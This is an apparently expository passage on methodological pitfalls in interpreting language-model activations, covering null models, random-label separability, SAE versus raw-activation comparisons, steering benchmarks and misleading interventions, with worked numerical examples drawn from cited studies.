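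Agreement between the three methods is weak evidence, because they all receive the same activations and can therefore make the same mistakes. If the prompts differ in length or format, each plot will show groups based on that difference. Similarly, methods that keep neighbours together will generally draw the random walk from earlier as a continuous path, whether or not the path means anything.

The methods may also share processing steps. In Pandey and colleagues' main plots, UMAP receives only the 50 principal components that PCA found in the layer 0 activations, so neither method can show a distinction that first appears in a later layer along a direction outside those components. These plots are only illustrations, since Pandey and colleagues compute all their measurements in the full activation space.

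Comparing the methods on data without the claimed structure would be more useful. If all three also show clusters in a point cloud that has none, their agreement on the real data is weak evidence that the clusters exist.

### Any labels can look separable

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP normally don't use labels. Supervised projections use them to find the directions that best separate the labelled groups. With more dimensions than examples, they can separate the groups however the labels are assigned, as noted earlier for the discriminant analysis of word pairs. A short derivation shows why.

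Let each row of the matrix $H$ be the activation for one of $N$ inputs, and let $y$ be a list of labels, each $+1$ or $-1$. If the rows are linearly independent, which is typical when there are more dimensions than inputs, then the direction

$$w = H^\top (H H^\top)^{-1} y$$

satisfies $Hw = y$ exactly. Projecting the inputs onto $w$ puts one group at $+1$ and the other at $-1$, with no spread within either. Nothing in the derivation requires the labels to mean anything, so coin flips would work just as well.

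We can see the problem by projecting new inputs. Suppose we fit $w$ to 24 random vectors with 1,152 independent coordinates and random labels. The 24 training points project to exactly $+1$ and $-1$, but new random vectors project to values around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, whatever their labels.

Karkada and colleagues found a related effect with real labels when they trained probes to predict the year from word embeddings. When the number of principal components reached the number of training examples, the training error fell to zero and the error on new examples peaked.

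Reducing the number of dimensions first doesn't always help, because selecting features by how well they separate labeled examples can also create the structure a plot shows. Suppose 16,384 features each fire at random on half of all inputs, and a researcher has five examples of each of two concepts. The chance that a given feature fires on all five examples of the first concept and none of the second is $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so about 16 features will separate the two concepts perfectly by luck. A plot of only those features will show two tight, distant clusters. An unbiased estimate of the separation requires selecting features on some examples and testing them on others.

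### Twelve emotions in Gemma 3 1B

A small, informal experiment from July 2026 illustrates several of these problems. An independent researcher had Gemma 3 1B write two stories for each of 12 emotions without naming the emotion, and trained a TopK SAE with 2,304 features on the layer 13 activations. The full feature codes for different emotions were almost the same, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.99. When the researcher kept only "emotion-exclusive" features, every cosine was exactly 0.

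The researcher presented the zeros as the main finding, but if an exclusive feature is one that fires for a single emotion, the zeros follow from the selection step and are not evidence about the model. Each feature then contributes to only one of the 12 codes, so every term in the dot product of two codes contains a zero, and the cosine must be 0. Shuffling the emotion labels among the stories and selecting exclusive features again would also give zeros.

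The cosines of 0.95 to 0.99 don't show that the model treats the emotions alike either, because a large shared component alone could produce them, as in the earlier example with four views. One such component could be a feature for past-tense narration that fires strongly in every story.

With only two stories per emotion, features exclusive to one emotion may not be about emotion at all. If one sad story is set in a lighthouse and a lighthouse feature fires only in that story, the feature counts as exclusive to sadness. Using many stories for each emotion, and requiring a feature to fire in most of them, would exclude such features.

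The experiment also applied PCA to the 12 average activations. The first two components explained 36.0% and 19.3% of the variance, compared with about 9% each if the variance were spread evenly over the 11 possible components. The researcher then labelled these components valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), after the axes of a well-known psychological model. Valence was the component that best separated happy from sad, and arousal was the one that best separated excited from calm. Labelling components this way would produce a valence axis and an arousal axis in any data.

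The other eight emotions are better evidence, because the rule for naming the axes didn't use them. All 12 reportedly fell in the quadrant that the psychological model predicts. If these eight had landed at random, the chance of this would be 1 in $4^8$, or about 1 in 65,000. This assumes that someone fixed the right quadrant for each emotion before seeing the plot, which isn't clear. A simple replication would find and name the axes using one story per emotion, then check where the other stories fall.

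The researcher also added the valence and arousal directions to the activations and reported that their cosines with these directions changed. Adding a vector to an activation tends to raise its cosine with that vector, so the reported change is partly a direct result of the addition. A better test would be to have readers rate the generated text without knowing which direction had been added.

### The same neuron in another dataset

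Selection also affects how researchers name a neuron or feature, because they usually look at the few inputs in one dataset that activate it most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron's strongest examples from one dataset often suggested a single, simple concept, but those from another dataset suggested a different one. They found the same for directions that combined many neurons.

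"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives two main reasons why a neuron can seem to detect different concepts in different datasets. Each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible sentences, and BERT places sentences from similar sources and topics near each other. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of one value for historical dates and another for song lyrics. In an encyclopaedia, the value for dates varies a lot and lyrics hardly occur, so the ten strongest examples will all be about dates. In a collection of lyrics, the same neuron will seem to detect a type of song. Someone who has seen only one of these lists has no reason to suspect that the neuron also responds to the other concept.

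Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing hypotheses on several datasets. Newer methods that predict a neuron's activity on unseen text reduce the risk of accepting a partial description, but they can still confirm one if the unseen text comes from the same source as the original text. The advice applies equally to measuring the angle between two concepts, since a direction estimated from one kind of text may partly represent that kind of text.

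### Choosing a null model

A null model shows what an analysis would find if the claimed structure were absent. The nonsense categories that reproduced the geometry of animal words in Gemma are one example. Null models differ in which properties of the real data they preserve, and a pattern that also appears in a null model may be due to the preserved properties alone.

| Null model | What it preserves | What it removes |
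|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Activations and group sizes | Any link between activations and labels |
| Labels shuffled among words of similar frequency | The above, plus each group's word frequencies | Any link beyond word frequency |
| Untrained network | Architecture and inputs | Everything the model learned |
| Random vectors | Labels and number of dimensions | All information about the inputs |
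| Covariance-matched Gaussian cloud | Mean, variances and correlations | Separate clusters, curves and other shapes |

Shuffled labels are a poor control for clusters found by k-means, as in the earlier study of maths problems, because k-means can produce much tighter groups than shuffling even when the data contain no clusters. Suppose 1,000 points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10. K-means with ten clusters will cut the line into ten pieces of length 1. The variance within each piece is $1/12$, compared with $100/12$ for the whole line. A random division into ten groups leaves almost all the variance inside the groups, so the k-means clusters look about 100 times tighter than the shuffled ones.

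Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, found that much of the evidence for clusters in language models came from this effect. Abrahao took hidden states from the next-to-last layer of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, averaged those that preceded each next token, and grouped the averages with k-means. The score was the variance within clusters relative to the distances between them. In a set of about 500 common tokens, the clusters scored 20–31 times better than shuffled ones. With around 25,000 tokens, the ratio was 703–865.

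To build a stricter null model, one computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the real vectors and then draws artificial ones as

$$x = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2} z,$$

where the coordinates of $z$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. This gives a single stretched cloud with the same variance in every direction as the real data. Running k-means on such clouds gave ratios of 12–25 for the smaller set of tokens and 458–769 for the larger one. The real clusters were therefore better than those in the structureless clouds by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.75.

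Abrahao calls this a lower bound on the learned structure, because real clusters help to stretch the cloud. For example, suppose two equal clusters lie at $-3$ and $3$ on a line, each with a variance of 1. The total variance is 10, so dividing the points into the two clusters reduces the variance tenfold. Cutting a Gaussian cloud with the same total variance in half at its centre reduces the variance by a factor of only 2.75. The real clusters contribute to the null model's apparent separation here, but the reduction for the clusters is still 3.6 times as large. An excess of 1.1 to 1.75 is compatible with some real grouping in language models, but it isn't evidence of sharply separate categories.

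A null model can also control for a confounding property, such as token frequency. Abrahao found that categories of more frequent tokens tended to lie closer to the overall mean, with an average rank correlation of −0.61 across 14 models. Shuffling categories only among tokens of similar frequency still gave −0.44, so about 70% of the correlation reflects how individual frequent tokens behave, and only the rest could be due to the categories.

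Untrained networks are a natural control for whether training produced a pattern, but the choice of categories can make the comparison unfair. Abrahao measured what share of the variance lay between categories at each stage of training. In OLMo-2-1B, a fully open model, the share was 0.2% before training and 10.8% at the end of the main training stage. But k-means had defined the categories from a final set of activations, so we would expect them to fit the trained model best. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the share peaked at 20.1% early in training, well above its final value, and parts of speech, which Abrahao didn't derive from the model, showed the same rise and fall. The opposite problem arises when random networks also score highly, as they did for the automatic descriptions of SAE features.

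Pandey and colleagues also use an untrained network as a control. They report that all of their main effects disappeared under this control and when they shuffled the order of the layers. The shuffling result is less informative because adjacent layers in any residual network have similar activations, so shuffling them makes even a random walk look jagged. To show that a path has a meaningful shape, one could compare it with random walks that have the same step sizes.

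A useful baseline for a probe is to train the same probe on random vectors. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) does this for probes that identify the relation between two nouns, such as hypernymy ("animal" is a more general term than "dog"). It subtracts the random probe's F1 score from the real probe's.

| Probe | F1 on real vectors | F1 on random vectors | Difference |
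|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Indirect hypernymy, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Indirect hypernymy, LLaDA-8B | 0.37 | 0.39 | −0.02 |

To test indirect hypernymy, Cao and colleagues trained probes on direct pairs, such as "robin" and "bird", and tested them on more distant ones, such as "robin" and "animal". Llama had its highest raw score on this task, but its advantage over random vectors was smaller than for direct pairs. LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked words, did slightly worse than random vectors despite a raw score of 0.37. The probe trained on random vectors probably scored well because all the test pairs belonged to two of the seven classes it had learned.

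Random vectors contain no information about the words, so this baseline measures how well a probe can do by learning which labels are common. It doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise about particular words. Cao and colleagues dealt with that separately by keeping all forms of a word in the same set, either training or test, so a probe trained on "leg" was never tested on "legs".

Missing data can also create a pattern. In an earlier version of the work, which Abrahao withdrew after an audit, a detector for unfamiliar documents measured how far a document's tokens lay from the category centres and reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.97. But only about 500 common tokens had a measured distance, and all the others received the same default value. The AUROC was high because unfamiliar documents contained more of these other tokens. When Abrahao scored only the tokens with measured distances, it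 fell to 0.36–0.45, which is worse than guessing.

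## Which space does best when they are compared on the same concepts?

To find out which space describes a concept best, researchers have to describe the same concepts in different spaces and score the results on the same task. Null models help show whether a pattern is real, but not which space describes it best.

### Detecting and steering yes-or-no concepts

Raw activations have usually detected known concepts at least as well as SAE features, as they did when Bondielli and colleagues classified parts of speech. This isn't surprising, because an SAE loses some of the information in an activation.

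SAE features might still help when labelled examples are few or unreliable, since a probe could then choose among a handful of meaningful features instead of fitting thousands of coordinates. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on SAE features outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods didn't consistently improve the results.

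AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compared methods for detecting concepts in Gemma-2 models and for steering the models towards them. Simple methods based on raw activations, such as the difference between the mean activations with and without a concept, were best at detection. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked better than changing its activations. SAE features were not competitive at either task.

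Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* that a feature can fire on text about a concept without making the model write about it. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods. A poor steering result may therefore come from the choice of features rather than the dictionary. Selecting features this way wouldn't help with detection, which depends on when a feature fires.

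### Concepts with many members

One direction may be enough for a yes-or-no concept such as refusal, but probably not for a concept with many members, such as animals. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of locating such concepts in four models, using animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years.

Each method gives a set of directions, which form the columns of a matrix $L$, and some methods also give an offset $b$. To test a method, Appapogu and colleagues drew random points

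$$s = Lz + b,$$

where the numbers in $z$ come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. While the model answered an unrelated request, they moved its activation $h$ part of the way towards $s$:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha s.$$

A judge model then gave the answers three scores from 0 to 2, for mentioning the concept, reading fluently and following the original request. A fourth score, also from 0 to 2, measured how varied the mentioned members were. The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of the four, so a low score on any one pulls it down sharply.

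| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |
| Differences between class means, with offset | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| PCA of raw activations, with offset | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| SAE features, no offset | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| One difference-in-means direction, no offset | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
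| Unrestricted directions around the concept's mean | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Prompting did best in every model except the smallest. Among the methods that change activations, subspaces of the raw activations beat SAE features in all four models, though in Llama the gap was small compared with the variation between concepts and data splits.

This comparison of the two spaces is confounded because the raw subspaces had an offset and the SAE features did not. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, representing general content, the presence of animals, and the type of animal. A neutral prompt gives $(10,0,0)$, and prompts about animals average $(10,5,0)$. With that average as the offset, a typical sample is $(10,5,1)$. Moving the neutral activation halfway towards this sample gives $(10,2.5,0.5)$, which keeps the general content and adds some animal content.

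Suppose an SAE has correctly found the animal direction, $(0,1,0)$. Without an offset, a sample might be $(0,10,0)$, and moving the activation halfway towards it gives $(5,5,0)$. This adds animal content but halves the general content. Because the random numbers are centred on zero, $(0,-10,0)$ is equally likely, and it moves the activation away from animals. An SAE with ReLU never produces a negative strength itself. The single difference-in-means direction has the same problem.

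Appapogu and colleagues found that removing the offset from the raw subspaces also lowered their scores, and they attribute much of the subspaces' advantage to the offset. A fairer test would sample along the SAE's directions around the same concept mean. The choice of directions also matters in three of the four models, where sampling in unrestricted directions around the mean failed. In the fourth, Gemma-3-1B, this sampling nearly matched the better methods.

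SAE features did better at producing members of a concept that were not in the data used to locate it. In Gemma-3-27B, they produced more new members than any other localization method for all four unordered concepts, including 57 animals and 51 countries, compared with 35 of each for the best raw subspaces. This may be because the SAE learned its directions from general text, while the raw subspaces came from about 30 examples of each concept. In Gemma-3-1B, however, the raw subspaces produced more new animals and vehicles than the SAE did.

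As a control, Appapogu and colleagues repeated the procedure on unrelated nouns, such as "king", "door" and "bread". If the methods find real structure, these nouns should score low, and the score should rise as a method uses more directions. Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B followed this trend, but some real concepts scored below the unrelated nouns in Gemma-3-27B and, with certain methods, in Qwen-3.5-4B. Appapogu and colleagues suggest that those concepts may have a shape that none of the methods fits. The control may also be too easy, because the list includes everyday words such as "city", "book" and "computer", which could appear in an answer without steering. Scoring unsteered answers against the same list would show how much this matters.

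For days of the week, they also fitted a closed curve through the mean activations of the seven days and sampled along it. In Gemma-3-27B, the curve scored 1.93, compared with 1.87 for prompting and 1.84 for the best flat subspace. In Llama, it scored 1.71, below all five flat subspaces with an offset. A curve may describe the days well but have little advantage for steering, because a flat subspace containing the curve also contains all seven days.

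### The circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to search for circles without choosing the concepts in advance. They grouped SAE features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They then reconstructed the activations from each group's features alone and plotted the main principal components of each reconstruction.

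In GPT-2, this produced circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in the right order. In Mistral 7B, it produced circles for days and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first reflected how strongly the features fired.

Bhalla and colleagues later found that decoder cosines were unreliable for grouping features that belong to one manifold, which seems to conflict with this success. One of the grouping methods that Engels and colleagues used helps explain the apparent conflict. It links any two directions whose cosine exceeds a threshold, then groups all directions connected by a chain of links. If seven features, one for each day of the week, are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, while days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, the links between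 neighbours still join all seven features into one group. A method that requires every pair in a group to be similar would split them.

Engels and colleagues searched for such shapes automatically by testing whether each two-dimensional cloud could be divided into simpler parts. A cloud counts as reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its two coordinates are statistically independent or belong to features that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because, however it is rotated, knowing one coordinate of a point narrows the other to at most two values. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined score for irreducibility. The score narrows the search considerably, but it doesn't pick out the circles on its own.

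Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models use the circles by giving them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 similar month problems. GPT-2 solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, even though it has both circles.

They then changed the day inside Mistral by moving its activation to another point on the circle. They found the circle in two ways:

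- **From raw activations:** they reduced the activations for these prompts to five principal components and trained a probe to map each day to its place on a circle.
- **From the SAE:** they projected the activations onto the plane that the feature groups had revealed and fitted the circle there.

In both cases, they replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. They measured success by the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new answer, so a more negative number means a stronger effect.

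| Where the circle came from | Tested at layer 8 | Tested at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations at layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| SAE plane at layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The raw probe worked better at the layer where it was trained but failed completely two layers earlier, where the SAE plane still worked. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have found a truer, or at least more robust, feature. Another possible reason is that the raw probe was trained on only 49 similar prompts, so it could rely on correlations specific to those prompts and that layer, while the SAE was trained on much more varied text. Training the raw probe on days of the week in ordinary text would help separate the two explanations. The result covers only one task in one model.

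The experiment used the SAE to find the plane, then located each day by its raw coordinates within that plane, not by its feature strengths. Bhalla and colleagues got their clearest plots of weekdays and colours in the same way.

### How an intervention can mislead

Plots and probes need to be confirmed by an intervention because they can find structure that the model doesn't use, such as the circles in GPT-2. But even a successful intervention doesn't always mean that the model normally uses that direction.

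*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes one way this can go wrong. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for one concept and −1 for another, but it has no effect on later layers. The second would affect later layers if it were nonzero, but it is always 0 on real inputs. The activations for the two concepts are therefore $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$.

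A researcher now tests the diagonal direction $v = (0.71, 0.71)$. The two activations have projections of 0.71 and −0.71 onto it. Changing the first activation's projection to match the second's means subtracting 1.41 times $v$:

$$(1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1).$$

The second coordinate is now −1, so the output changes. The intervention has switched on a pathway that real inputs never use, which makes it look as if the model represents the concept along $v$.

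When the two coordinates are tested separately, changing the first from 1 to −1 has no effect because later layers don't use it, and copying the second from one activation to the other has no effect because it is 0 in both. The diagonal works only because it combines a coordinate that varies with the concept and one that controls the output. It can still be used for steering, but it is a mistake to conclude that the model ordinarily uses it to represent the concept.

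The circle experiment is less exposed to this problem because its raw probe uses only the five directions along which the activations vary most, which exclude any direction that never varies on real inputs. Engels and colleagues set everything outside the circle to its average, since other components might carry the original day and interfere with the test. Their result therefore shows that the circle is enough to determine the answer, but not that the model relies only on the circle when the rest of the activation is intact.

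Steering benchmarks are more likely to favor unrealistic activations, because they give a high score to any direction that produces the right text. MAxBench reduces this risk by keeping the lengths of its samples within the range of real activations, but an activation of normal length can still point in a direction that no real input produces.

### Looking for triangles in Gemma-2-9B

A model could represent the probabilities that it is in each of three situations as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one situation. Small transformers trained on artificial sequences develop such shapes. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for them in a large language model.

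Random points also form triangles, so a triangle is meaningful only if positions inside it carry information. Levinson grouped the 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B by the subspaces that their decoder directions span, and fitted a triangle or a higher-dimensional simplex to each group's contribution to the activations. Thirteen groups passed the initial screening, compared with three when Levinson divided the features at random into groups of the same sizes.

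The main test measured whether a point's coordinates in the simplex predicted the next token's probabilities better than any single feature in the group. If each feature merely covers one region of the triangle, the best single feature should predict just as well. Levinson repeated the comparison for 50 tokens, using points near the corners and points in the interior. Of the 13 groups, three passed near the corners and four passed in the interior. Two passed both, so five passed at least once. None of the three null groups passed either test.

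With so few null groups, this contrast is weak evidence. If real and null groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the 13 real groups about 29% of the time. The null groups were also mostly larger, with 51, 47 and 17 features, while the real ones had 4 to 26. The coordinates had to beat the best feature in the group, which is harder in a larger group. The difference in how many groups passed the initial screening is probably better evidence of real structure.

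The comparison also favors the simplex because it sets at least two independent coordinates against one feature. Two ordinary features that each predict something different could together beat either one alone without representing any uncertainty. A stricter test would compare the coordinates with the best two or three features together.

Steering also gave some support for one group, whose six features seemed to distinguish third-person, first-person and second-person text. When Levinson pushed activations towards a corner, a judge model recognised the intended kind of text with a score of 0.419, compared with 0.150 to 0.358 for the null groups. The effect came from moves between third and first person. The judge could hardly identify the second-person corner even in unsteered text.

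That group passed the predictive test only near the corners. Its coordinates had no predictive value in the interior, where a mixture of possibilities should matter most. There is therefore better evidence that Gemma-2-9B distinguishes first from third person than that it represents uncertainty between them as a point in a triangle. Levinson presents the results as preliminary.

### When the same axis appears in two spaces

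Another approach is to check whether a pattern from one space reappears in another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how chat models represent the characters they play. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as "consultant", "pirate" and "ghost". They averaged the raw activations over the response tokens for each role, then applied PCA to these averages.

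In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters to roles such as "reviewer" and "consultant". The roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between any two models. Lu and colleagues then added the model's default Assistant persona, which they had left out of the PCA. It was close to one end of the first component but nearer the middle of the next nine.

They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default persona minus the average for the roles. Its similarity to the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. This is only partly independent confirmation, because a default persona that is extreme along only one component will differ from the average role mostly along that component. Steering gives more independent support, since pushing activations slightly away from the Assistant end made the models more willing to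 adopt other identities.

In a January 2026 project for a BlueDot course, Demir found a similar pattern in SAE features, using Gemma 3 27B and an SAE with about 65,000 features at layer 40. PCA on the feature profiles of different roles again placed assistant-like roles at one end of the first component and heavy role-play at the other.

This suggests that the axis doesn't depend entirely on the choice between raw activations and feature codes. But Demir used a different model from those in the original study and reported no measure of agreement, so the strength of the match is unclear. Both analyses could also reflect writing style, since a pirate and a consultant use different words. To compare the spaces directly, one could give the same responses to one model, compute each role's position in both spaces, and correlate the two sets of positions.

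A common way to compare spaces more directly is to take a concept's direction in the raw activations and find the SAE feature whose decoder direction has the highest cosine with it. This cosine needs a baseline, because even the best match among 65,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.07. A low cosine can also be misleading. If a concept's direction is an equal sum of four features at right angles to one another, its cosine with each is only 0.5, even though the four together describe it exactly. It is better to measure how much of the concept's direction lies in the space spanned by several features, and to compare that with the same number of random ones.

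Both directions also have to come from the same layer. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 models. In the layers around each concept's main separation peak, the cosine between the concept's first and last directions averaged only 0.285. The corresponding figure for estimation noise was 0.970, so noise can't explain the rotation. An SAE feature and a concept direction from different layers could therefore disagree even if both are accurate.

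Henry also removed the concept directions from the activations, which reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. Henry therefore describes the directions as causal, but the test measures separation inside the model, not a change in its output. Some of the reduction also follows from geometry. If a removed direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the difference between the two mean activations, removing it shortens that difference by 56%, even if no later layer uses that direction.

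### Comparing all three spaces

None of these studies measures the same concepts in raw activations, feature codes and output scores on a single dataset. The closest is *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), which defines three ways to compare two SAE features. Decoder similarity compares their directions in activation space, activation similarity compares when they fire, and causal similarity compares how they change the model's output.

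The paper proves that decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even when the SAE reconstructs activations perfectly. For small changes, causal similarity is approximately the cosine between the two decoder directions after multiplying each by the Jacobian from the activation to the output. Two features at a wide angle in activation space can therefore have identical effects on the output if the direction in which they differ has no effect on the later layers.

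The similarities can differ freely in theory but may still be related in practice. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared decoder cosines with the similarity of automatically written descriptions for 95,206 pairs of features from 136 SAEs. The median rank correlation within an SAE was 0.43, and the correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs. The paper concludes that the cosine can stand in for similarity of meaning. That seems reasonable for averages over many pairs, but with a correlation of 0.43, many individual pairs can be exceptions.

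Decoder cosines are even less informative about how features affect one another. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two features can jointly activate a later one even though neither resembles it. For example, the later feature might fire when the activation along its direction exceeds 0.5. If two earlier features each have a cosine of 0.3 with that direction and each add one unit to the activation, each contributes 0.3, so the later feature fires only when both are present and the total reaches 0.6.

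Output logits can represent choices other than words. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, selects which of seven larger models handles the next step of a problem. A linear layer called the head maps one of the small model's hidden states, which has about 1,000 coordinates, to ten logits. Seven of the logits determine which larger model is used, and the other three determine whether it plans, carries out or checks the work.

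These logits are a very narrow projection of the hidden state. Only the differences within each set affect the choice, so the decision depends on at most eight directions. A geometry problem and a physics problem that call for the same model in the same role can have nearly identical logits, even when a probe can easily tell their hidden states apart. Comparing tasks by these logits therefore shows which ones the coordinator treats alike. Hidden states also show other differences between tasks that the coordinator could have used. A head trained for a different decision would group the same hidden states differently.
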